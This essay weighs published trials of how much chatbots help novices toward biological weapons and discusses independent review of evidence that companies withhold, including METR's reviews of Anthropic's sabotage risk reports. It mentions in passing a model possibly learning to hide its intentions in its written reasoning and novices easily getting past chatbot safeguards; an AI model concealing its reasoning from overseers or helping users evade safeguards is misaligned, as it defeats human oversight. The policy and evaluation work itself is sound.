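OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the gains was statistically significant. It had made many comparisons across several tasks and measures, and with 20 comparisons, one can expect to see one significant result by luck. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, as it disclosed in a footnote, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, for example, each would need a p-value below 0.005. If OpenAI had tested only total accuracy, the gain would have been significant.

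The correction is standard practice, but it reduces false alarms by making real effects easier to miss. OpenAI acknowledged that missing a danger could be far worse than raising a false alarm. The trial seems to have given weak evidence of a small benefit, mostly for people who already knew biology. This fits Anthropic's judgement in July 2023 that the effect was "likely small", though the trial tested a different company's model.

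The trial gave less support to the idea that a lack of knowledge stops attackers. OpenAI found that dangerous step-by-step methods were already easier to find online than it had expected, and concluded that laboratory access and expertise were more likely to be the bottleneck.

Casagrande co-wrote OpenAI's report, so this trial, like RAND's, was not fully independent of the 2023 red team. But OpenAI published the scores while keeping its tasks and marking scheme secret. This showed, six months after Anthropic's blog post, that a company could release its results without revealing the biological details.

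### Models overtake the virologists

In 2025 the biosecurity group SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a newer model's results, the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and 172 of its 279 questions include images. A correct answer requires picking every true statement from a list, so guessing rarely works.

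*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on the test, with 15 to 30 minutes for each question and free use of the internet. OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of them, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Jasper Götting of SecureBio told the magazine that he and his team were shocked, because they had designed the test to probe knowledge that people gain from lab work. Anthropic reported that Claude had gone from below the experts' level to comfortably above it within a year.

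SecureBio's test is the best public support for two parts of the 2023 warning, that models give accurate answers and that they were improving quickly. Casagrande had relayed a colleague's opinion that the models could troubleshoot like a postdoctoral researcher, and the test measured a very similar ability. But SecureBio tested the models without human users, so the scores don't measure how much a novice would gain from using one.

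### Anthropic adds safeguards

Anthropic tried to measure that gain with small controlled studies. *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) describes one in which novices with the company's latest model wrote somewhat better plans for acquiring a weapon than novices without it. Even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic concluded in March 2025 that its models could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps. That was 15 months after Casagrande said that models able to truly aid misuse might be a year away.

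Two months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, including filters that block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic's policy requires these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use such weapons. The company explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but added the protections as a precaution because it "could not rule out the need" for them.

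Part of the reason was another planning trial. Participants had up to two days to write a plan, some with only the internet and others with a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Anthropic reported that participants using its Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, gave the same account in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

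This is the strongest published evidence for the 2023 warning. The trial used an unprotected model and a control group, and the decision came two months before the start of Amodei's window. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and it withheld the details of the threats it was most concerned about to avoid encouraging anyone to attempt them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the marking scheme covered the steps that actually stop attackers.

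Within a year the official reason for the protections had changed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it applied them because of the model's "demonstrated capabilities". It also admitted, in a passage quoted by Transformer, that restrictions on information limited its understanding of who might attack and what they could do. Anthropic therefore makes such decisions partly on evidence it does not publish, and without some relevant information that governments withhold.

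### 153 novices in a laboratory

A written plan doesn't show that someone can carry it out in a laboratory. In 2024 Anthropic had run a pilot study in a real laboratory, but with just eight people and fairly basic tasks. Anthropic saw no benefit from Claude. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 attempting five tasks. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that stood in for making a virus, using harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody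 taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they had to work out which supplies they needed.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the study. This conflict of interest is much less worrying than it would otherwise be, because the researchers registered the design in advance and the people who judged the results did not know who had used a chatbot.

Four people with chatbots completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), against five without (6.6 per cent). In the chatbot group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of the others, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The chatbot group also got further through the work, with more of its members completing 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues chose to pool the tasks, and estimated that chatbots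 made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that chatbots made success less likely, to 2.62.

So few people finished that the main result is largely inconclusive. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without chatbots and 40 per cent with them. They calculate that, at the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

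Those figures make the trial decent evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one. If chatbots doubled the odds, the trial would still have a 64 per cent chance of finding no significant effect, compared with about 95 per cent if chatbots made no difference. The likelihood ratio is 0.64 ÷ 0.95, or 0.67, so an official who started out 20 per cent sure that chatbots doubled the odds should drop only to about 14 per cent. For a tripling, the ratio is 0.28, and an official who started out 20 per cent sure should drop to about 7 per cent.

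A study could miss a real benefit. Suppose a novice has a 40 per cent chance of completing each of three tasks, so that about 6 per cent of novices complete all three. If a chatbot raises each chance to 50 per cent, 12.5 per cent complete all three. That nearly doubles the danger, but in a group of 77 it means about ten people finish instead of five, and a difference that small can easily disappear by luck.

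### Why the tests disagree

Better models can't explain why chatbots did well in one kind of test and poorly in another. Anthropic's planning trial and the laboratory trial both included Claude Opus 4, and some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study used it too.

That study, by researchers at SecureBio and the AI company Scale AI, compared novices with and without chatbots on eight sets of biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without chatbots to 17 per cent with them, a little over threefold. Zhang and colleagues report that chatbots made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with chatbots scored 28 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for experts. Only ten people did the written tests, though each answered questions both with and without a chatbot.

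Part of the explanation is that the expert who writes a quiz question has already described the problem in the right terms and left out whatever doesn't matter. A novice at a bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and recognise a bad answer. In the laboratory trial, people who used the chatbots heavily did no better at growing cells than people who used them lightly, and 40 per cent of the chatbot group never uploaded a picture. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Zhang and colleagues found that even on the quizzes, novices using the models often did worse than the models alone.

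Written tests may also overstate how much a chatbot helps, because markers can only give credit for what people write down. OpenAI noticed that people using GPT-4 wrote longer answers with more relevant details, but it couldn't tell whether they had learned more or had just written more down.

Chatbots gave no advantage on one virology design task. The organisers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the need to search for it. They had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so the result is shaky. But it fits with the experience of RAND's best team, which got its ideas from the literature. If much of a chatbot's value lies in finding the right source, an attacker who is good at searching has less to gain from using one.

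The laboratory trial could understate the risk. Its participants were mostly undergraduates with four hours of training in how to use chatbots, while an attacker might be more skilled and more determined. It also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which a chatbot might help with. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated attackers than novices. In OpenAI's trial, the biologists gained more than the students, but they also had the version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse requests, so it is unclear whether their expertise or the model made the difference.

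### Are models already dangerous?

Some researchers think these trials miss a danger that is already here. In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that the need for hands-on skill is a poor safeguard. They listed the elements of a successful technical project that a model can describe in text. They then questioned three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and reported that all three gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus. In this first version of the paper, they warned that the time for useful safety tests "may have already closed". The summary of the version RAND later published says more mildly that better tests might not be enough.

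If they are right, Casagrande's forecast came true almost when predicted, and no company can recall the open-weight model. But as in the 2023 red teaming, specialists asked the questions and judged the answers, and the published summaries mention no novice who tried to follow the guidance. Hong and colleagues did give novices newer models, and saw no significant gain on the core tasks.

The control group results unexpectedly lend some support to Brent and McKelvey. More than half of the novices who had only the internet learned to grow cells, a task that supposedly requires learning from a mentor. Anthropic drew a similar lesson from its eight-person pilot. Hands-on skill may therefore be a lower barrier than sceptics think, at least for some tasks. That would make the world more dangerous than it looked, but the added danger can't be attributed to chatbots, because these novices succeeded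 without them.

Sceptics point to how rare attacks are. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, which makes it hard to know whether lack of knowledge is the barrier. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine every year, and hardly any of the recipients attack anyone. This is a good argument that the overall risk is low, but it is less useful for judging how much a chatbot adds to that risk, since a chatbot could matter most to the few people who have the motive but lack the training.

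### Scoring the forecasts

| Claim made in 2023 | Evidence since | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The effect of current models was "likely small" (Anthropic) | A small, uncertain gain in OpenAI's trial; none in RAND's, with safeguards on | Right, as far as anyone has tested it |
| The effect was growing fast (Anthropic) | Rising quiz scores; much better written plans by 2025 | Right for knowledge and planning, unproven for laboratory work |
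| Models that could truly aid misuse might be available within about a year (Casagrande) | Brent and McKelvey think that 2024 models qualified; Anthropic judged in March 2025 that its own could not reliably guide a novice | Probably too early |
| Unless someone prevented it, the next year's models would no longer make too many errors for a long scientific project (Casagrande) | Models from mid-2025 often gave wrong details on one of the three core laboratory tasks | Too early |
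| By mid-2025 to mid-2026 there was a substantial risk that unprotected models could supply every missing step (Amodei, in writing) | Much better plans in Anthropic's own trial; no significant gain on the core laboratory tasks | Partly supported |
| The biological risks were "likely to come" in that period (Amodei, at the hearing) | The same | Not shown |

The two verdicts on Amodei could still change. Both trials published in February 2026 used models from around the start of his window, and models kept improving until the end of it. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* combines several biological tests into a single index, which was still rising in 2026. SecureBio also expects the danger to grow gradually, with no clear threshold. If so, it may never be clear whether a forecast that the risk will "come" by a certain year was right.

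Amodei's written forecast applied only if developers did not put safeguards in place, and it isn't clear how well they have. Zhang and colleagues write that about 90 per cent of the novices with chatbots reported little difficulty in getting past the safeguards, but the figure is weaker evidence than that because it counts people who gave no sign of difficulty. Some of the questions also avoided explicitly hazardous material, so a well-designed safeguard might not have needed to block them.

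The written forecast's phrase about missing steps is harder to check. In 2023 Anthropic's experts had particular steps in mind that models could not yet supply, and the company has never said publicly which ones. It could ask its 2026 models the same questions about those steps and publish how many they now answer correctly, without revealing the questions. Until it does, outsiders can measure how much the models have improved, but they can't check whether the models have reached the point that Amodei described to the Senate.

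## Who can examine withheld evidence on the public's behalf?

An outsider could put Anthropic's 2023 questions to its newest models and publish the scores while keeping the questions secret. Anthropic proposed something similar at the time, in its blog post about the findings. It called for new, impartial organisations to work between AI developers and the government, carrying out national security tests with "appropriate safeguards to handle sensitive information". Anthropic was also piloting a process for reporting such risks, and ways of reducing them, to other developers and to officials. It did not say whether the new organisations would tell the public what they found.

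A cleared reviewer is someone outside the organisation making a claim who has permission to see the withheld evidence and report on it. The reviewer can then publish an attestation, a statement that they have seen the evidence and that it does or does not support the claim.

### How a cleared review works

Most versions of the procedure have five steps.

1. Choose the reviewers. They need enough knowledge to notice what is missing, and no stake in the answer. A claim about chatbots and biological weapons calls for a virologist, but also for someone who knows how to run a controlled trial.
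2. Authorise them. A government can grant a security clearance after checking someone's background, or a company can use a confidentiality agreement. The agreement should protect hazardous details and trade secrets but leave the reviewers free to disagree in public.
3. Give them full access. They should get the raw results, the tests that found nothing, and the complete version of any document that the public sees with passages removed.
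4. Let them question and retest. Reviewers can interview staff, mark a sample of answers themselves and run some of the tests again.
5. Publish their conclusion. The statement should list what they read, what they asked for and did not get, and whether they agree with the claim. It should also tell readers whether any redaction, the removal of a passage before publication, hides something that matters to the conclusion.

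If two reviewers had done this with the Anthropic and Gryphon study at the end of 2023, they might have reported that they re-marked 100 answers and agreed with the experts on 90 (these figures are invented), that later models did clearly better than earlier ones, and that the study had no comparison with a search engine. A statement like this contains no biology, but it would have done much to settle whether the answers were accurate, and critics would not have had to guess which experiments existed.

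### The bird flu papers of 2011

Influenza research provides the main precedent. In 2011 two teams with US government funding, one led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird influenza so that it could spread through the air between laboratory mammals. H5N1 rarely infects people but has killed about half of the people known to have caught it. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. Before either was published, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read both.

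In December 2011 the board advised the journals, which it had no power to command, to publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. The editor of *Science* was willing to consider this advice, but wanted the government to plan how to get the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them. Some of those scientists tracked influenza in birds and wanted to know which changes in the virus to look for.

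Nobody set up such a system in time, partly because officials could not agree on who should hold the full papers and decide who deserved a copy. US export rules exempt openly published research, so sending the full papers privately to colleagues abroad could have needed a licence, even though publishing them would not. Officials also worried that anyone could use freedom of information law to request the copies held by federal agencies. Countries that supplied virus samples had only recently agreed to share them in return for some of the benefits, and a secret American list of approved readers might have offended them.

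In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, most of them influenza researchers and public health officials. They concluded that a system for restricted sharing could not be ready quickly, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper to the journal. He objected, but applied and received it.

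The advisory board met again at the end of March, when it read revised versions, questioned both scientists and received a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revisions had made the results clearer, including that Fouchier's altered virus was less deadly when it spread through the air than early press reports had suggested. The board also gave more weight to the value of the details for tracking influenza. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

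One member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter to the government that the organisers had arranged the March meeting to produce that result. He thought the speakers were one-sided and the classified briefing was badly incomplete. If he was right, the board had the same problem as an official briefed by a company, because even people who can read a full paper depend on others for evidence about its risks.

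The reversal partly reflects well on cleared review. People who had read the papers changed their minds when they learned more, and the vote showed outsiders that a third of the board still disagreed about one of them. But the board had first chosen redaction assuming that the redacted details would be shared privately with scientists who could use them. Once that failed, the practical choice was between publishing everything and keeping the details from those scientists.

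The influenza precedent is only partly discouraging for AI. Many laboratories around the world had a use for the influenza details, but only a handful of people need to read a red team's questions to judge whether a company has described its results fairly. With their attestation, there is little need to decide who else should get a copy. However, the influenza scientists wanted to publish and an outside panel asked them to hold back. An AI developer that prefers secrecy has less reason to cooperate with its reviewers.

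### Current designs

Six current designs differ most in who reads the evidence and in what the public gets afterwards.

| Design | Who sees the withheld evidence | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation in a developer's report | An independent body | A short statement alongside the developer's results |
| Evaluator's own report | A private organisation that tests the model | The evaluator's results, without hazardous details or trade secrets |
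| Government testing | Staff of a public institute | Whatever summary the institute or developer releases |
| Frontier AI audit | Private auditors with access to the whole company | A summary or redacted audit |
| AI Threat Fusion Center | Officials and company staff with clearances | No regular report in the proposal |
| Tiered data access | Scientists whose applications succeed | The published paper, with the hazardous data held back |

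Attestation is the easiest option to add to existing practice. STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests by McCaslin and colleagues, asks a developer that omits a dangerous detail to give it to an independent third party and publish that party's statement. It suggests a government AI institute as the third party. STREAM flags the criteria most likely to create a hazard, but developers may also use an attestation for any other detail they reasonably believe would be harmful to publish.

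In Gryphon's case, an institute could have read the marking key and confirmed that it was sound. But confirming one detail can make readers too confident in the rest. An institute that had checked only the marking key would not know whether the company had run a second test with less alarming results.

SecureBio runs its own tests instead of relying on a developer's. It follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations that includes SecureBio. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, chooses its own methods and discloses who paid. It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but never accepts funding that depends on the result. It also keeps some test questions entirely private and compares a model's scores on those and its other questions, which could reveal whether the model had learned the test.

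Developers see SecureBio's report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". SecureBio itself withholds hazardous biological information. It decides what to withhold using a list of questions that models should refuse, along with advice from academics, civil society and governments. When it removes something, it tells readers whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

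This rule is the clearest in any of the designs, and it would have helped in 2023, when the public could not tell whether Anthropic was withholding scores because they were dangerous or for some other reason. But a fact can be both unfavourable and commercially sensitive. A company might sincerely regard the details of a failed safeguard as a trade secret, for example. Readers would then have to rely mainly on SecureBio's duty to disclose whether a cut matters.

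A public institute can test models without selling anything to the developer. In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, reported that several unnamed models had answered more than 600 expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. It published these results but kept the questions secret. Later that year, it and its US counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested a new version of Claude before and around its release, including on biology.

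Public institutes can also compare a company's claims with secret intelligence about attackers, which private evaluators normally cannot see. Their weakness has been limited access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A week is long enough to run existing questions but far too short for a trial with human participants like the eight-week laboratory study.

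Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only put questions to the model and read its answers, with minimal information about how it works. At the middle level, they can see some of its inner workings and get substantial information about it. At the highest, they can see everything and train the model further. More access makes it easier to find abilities that the model does not readily show, but it also gives evaluators more knowledge of how to defeat the safeguards, so evaluators with full access would themselves hold hazardous information.

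In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose auditing whole companies as well as single models. Auditors would check safety claims using internal records, staff interviews and the models themselves. The full audit would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders would get a summary or redacted version. A company might show an especially sensitive document to only some of the auditors, on its own premises.

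One proposal grades audits by four assurance levels. It describes the first as the peak of current practice, though auditors at that level still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Readers of an attestation therefore need to know which level the audit reached, because "an independent expert agrees" could mean that the expert checked the company's records or only accepted them without checking.

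Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. For example, if reviewers endorse a sound claim 90 per cent of the time and an unsound one 30 per cent of the time, an undecided reader should be 75 per cent confident in a claim after an endorsement (0.9 ÷ 1.2). If the company can quietly ask up to three reviewers, who judge independently, and publish the first endorsement it gets, the reader should be only about 60 per cent confident. Announcing each reviewer's appointment in advance would prevent this.

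Companies and private reviewers may lack the classified knowledge needed to judge a biological threat. To address this, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, where the US government and AI companies would share secret information. Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wants the centre to begin with biology because she sees fairly wide agreement that biological risks from AI are approaching.

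A small core of experts would hold full clearances. Others could get one-time access to particular secrets, and the centre would write less-classified summaries for people without clearance. It would also run classified tests of AI models. To encourage companies to take part, Hersman would bar the government from using the information companies share to punish them, and would give them a role in governing the centre.

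The centre could be very useful to an official who wants to know whether a lack of knowledge is stopping attackers. It would do less for the public, because Hersman proposes no regular public report, and a body that companies help govern would be an awkward choice to check those companies' warnings. The same cleared experts could write attestations, but only if the centre had a duty to publish and companies had no say over the conclusions.

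Tiered data access comes closest to what the influenza scientists lacked. In October 2025 *Science* published a Microsoft-led study of AI-designed proteins and a weakness in the software that DNA sellers use to screen orders. Before publishing, the researchers worked with makers of the software to reduce the weakness. They then sorted their remaining data and code into tiers by hazard and gave them to a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, to look after.

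Scientists who want the material must disclose their identity, employer and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts considers each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on use and confidentiality. Unlike an attestation, this access lets a sceptic repeat the work. Microsoft gave the non-profit an endowment to pay for the system, which has provisions for releasing material once it is no longer dangerous and for passing the collection to another organisation. Gryphon's questions could be stored in the same way, so that a critic with the right training could apply to run them against a search engine.

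### What happened when outsiders read the missing passages

The best public record of reviewers judging a company's redactions comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Its reviews mostly dealt with whether AI models might sabotage their developer's work or speed up AI research. None concerned biology, so they are evidence only about the review procedure.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a process that took about ten weeks. Anthropic gave a small team the full report, the version it planned to publish and an internal review. The team then asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions about how it had trained and tested the model, and followed up on five topics.

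These questions exposed an error. Anthropic had at first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. A model under such pressure might learn to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reviewer who had only read the document would probably have missed the error.

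METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistency. If one employee in five knew of a problem, a single interview would have a 20 per cent chance of reaching someone who did, compared with about 89 per cent for ten interviews.

Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions by four criteria: what kind of information was missing, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they mattered to any disagreement about the report's claims. METR found the redactions fairly small and reasonable. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic summarised one important group of redacted facts, about differences between models. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text for confidential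 information before publication, but made no changes.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied the same four criteria to a report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found several supporting claims weak. METR acknowledged that its confidence came partly from outside the report, because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

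METR (2026) also reviewed an Anthropic report on whether AI could automate research, and did not think the company's evidence supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. An official in 2023 needed the same distinction between whether a claim was true and whether the evidence offered for it was sufficient. A reviewer might well have believed that chatbots would soon help attackers and also have found that Anthropic's experiment did not establish it.

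The redactions became much more important in November 2026, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was considerably speeding up the company's progress. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the cut material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some items hard to describe without revealing the withheld information. It also said that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Readers therefore know how much evidence was withheld, which they never did with the 2023 biology findings, but they have to rely on METR's judgement about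 what that evidence means.

For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of the company's August report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Anthropic also printed an objection by one of its Claude models to the full redaction of a passage in the August report. Readers learned from it that the redaction was open to dispute. But Anthropic trains the model and chose to print its comments, so the objection cannot replace an outside review.

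On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked to see the unredacted version of METR's assessment of AI research. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused a week later, but accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing (White, 2026). Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He argued that even if there is good reason not to publish commercial secrets, that doesn't justify withholding them from a committee that has to scrutinise the industry.

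In July 2023 Anthropic offered any interested senator a fuller private account of its biology findings. The two cases involve different secrets, but they suggest that a legislator who gets such an offer should ask for the complete document or for a report by reviewers who have read it.

### Too few people to ask

Cleared review needs people who understand both biological weapons and language models, and there are few of them. Hersman expects government clearances to remain slow, and the pool of cleared people to stay small and limited to US citizens. AI companies employ many people from other countries, so she thinks sharing the most sensitive information widely within those companies would be unrealistic.

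Reviewers would not have needed a government clearance for most of the 2023 evidence, though, because the questions and scores belonged to private firms, which could share them under a confidentiality agreement, as Anthropic did with METR. Clearances matter most for the claim that a lack of knowledge is what stops attackers, because some of the evidence about past and present attackers is secret. A panel could include one or two cleared members for that part and report their conclusion separately.

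Every additional reader is another possible source of a leak. METR (2026) reports that in March attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and that in May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

Reviewers can limit how much sensitive information could be stolen from them. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. For biology, it would be safer still for reviewers to examine the hazardous material where it is already held. Charnock and colleagues point to reading rooms on the company's premises and temporary accounts that expire automatically, both of which other industries already use. A reviewer could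 read Gryphon's questions in such a room and leave with only a set of scores.

### Reviewers who think like the company

Many of the people qualified to review a claim about AI and biological weapons are already worried about the subject, often because that worry led them to study it. Some have also worked for AI companies or had the same funders as those companies. A panel drawn from this group could endorse a poorly supported warning in good faith because it fits what its members already believe.

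Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. The company has begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and is working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the group takes no payment for its risk assessments, but AI companies do give it access to their models and free use of them. An evaluator that needs access for its next project has some reason to stay on good terms with a company, even if the company doesn't pay it.

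METR's record is mixed evidence of its independence. It has criticised Anthropic's reasoning in public, found a counting error and suggested that the company may have missed its own warning threshold. But it has also agreed every time that the immediate risk of catastrophe was low. METR may have been right, since no such catastrophe has happened. However, a reviewer who shared the company's outlook would probably have reached the same conclusion, so agreement alone cannot show how independent METR is.

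Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit jobs and the industry. They also want a separate body that could inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation. These measures would reduce the influence of money but do little about an outlook that auditors share with the industry.

The better remedy is to put a qualified sceptic on the panel. For the 2023 findings, this could have been a researcher like Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes and doubts that written knowledge is the main obstacle. If a sceptic who had read everything still signed an attestation, it would be far more convincing than one from someone who was already alarmed. The panel should also publish its disagreements. The 12 to 6 vote on Fouchier's paper gave the public more information than a single agreed statement would have.

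### Who chooses what gets reviewed?

An independent, well-informed reviewer can still have too narrow a task. METR's 2025 review excluded biological weapons because the report it examined did. METR's preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 covered only the model's ability to do AI research (METR, 2026). METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few tests of its own over 10 business days. METR drafted the summary without payment, but Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text.

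Developers have some legitimate reasons to limit the scope of a review. They have to supply staff and secure systems, and a reviewer who could demand anything might delay a release for months. But a company that controls the scope can get a favourable review of its strongest evidence and leave the rest unexamined. A reader who sees the reviewer's name may not notice how little of the company's case the review covered.

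The scope of the review could instead depend on what the company claims. If a company tells a legislature that its model may soon help people make biological weapons, reviewers should be able to examine everything it relied on for that statement and any similar tests it left out. The attestation should also list any requests the company refused, such as a request for test scores. This gives developers a reason to cooperate, because a refusal would be embarrassing in a public report.

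### When sharing could be a crime

Export controls could still prevent a willing company from sharing its evidence. They restrict the transfer of information that could help someone make a weapon, which can include showing it to a foreign citizen inside the United States. Hersman warns that passing on controlled findings could expose an AI company to civil penalties and criminal liability, so it is safer for the company to withhold them. Competition law can also deter rival developers from sharing information with each other.

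She proposes legal protection for companies that share information in good faith, modelled on a 2015 US law about cybersecurity information. This protection would probably need legislation. Meanwhile, a formal centre with a clear mandate could decide who may receive which information, so that each company would not have to work it out alone.

Much of a review can avoid export controls. A table of scores that names no topic is far less likely to fall under them than the answers are, and American reviewers could read the answers in the United States without sending anything abroad. Foreign experts would then see less, including some at the UK institute, which has more experience of testing models than most governments. The two countries would do well to reach an agreement on this before another alarming result arrives. In 2012 the influenza scientists and their governments ran out of time because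 they tried to settle such questions when two finished papers were already awaiting publication.

### Someone still has to be trusted

One objection to cleared review is that people must then trust METR or SecureBio instead of Anthropic, and cannot check those groups' reasoning any better. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, takes a version of this objection seriously in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. If evaluators report only a general verdict, nobody can tell whether they did a good job, and companies can get away with hiring friendly ones.

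Cotra writes about humanity losing control of AI, where the science is young and experts disagree about how to interpret the evidence. She accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she doesn't want them to have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions too.

Her distinction also works for biology, even though far more of the evidence has to stay secret. Two virologists with a marking key can usually settle the fairly narrow question of whether a model's answer about a pathogen is correct, but whether correct answers would lead to more attacks is a matter of judgement. Reviewers could therefore ask the public to trust their marking, while publishing the success rates, the study design and their reasoning about attackers for anyone to criticise.

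Readers have to take something on trust in any case. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) found the August 2026 report moderately reassuring because it revealed a good deal that the company did not have to disclose, but only on the presumption that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. A reviewer with clearance can test that presumption, and a second reviewer, chosen by someone else, can check the first reviewer's work. If they report separately, each risks having a mistake exposed by the other. Anthropic and Gryphon faced no such risk in 2023, because the only outsiders who had heard the details were people the two firms had chosen to tell.

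## What must AI companies now disclose, and to whom?

In July 2023 no US law required Anthropic to test its models for biological risks or to tell anyone the results. That month, it and six other companies announced voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have their own staff and outside experts test models before release, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to publish reports on major new models, covering tests for dangerous capabilities. Each company decided for itself how much it could responsibly disclose, so Anthropic could keep its scores private without breaking its commitments.

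### The 2023 executive order

An executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the federal government the results of their red teaming. Until official testing guidelines were ready, these had to include any results on whether a model made it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that allows a president to demand information from industry for national defence.

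The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was above public estimates for any model then on the market. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order also commissioned studies of how AI might affect biological threats and a framework for screening DNA orders.

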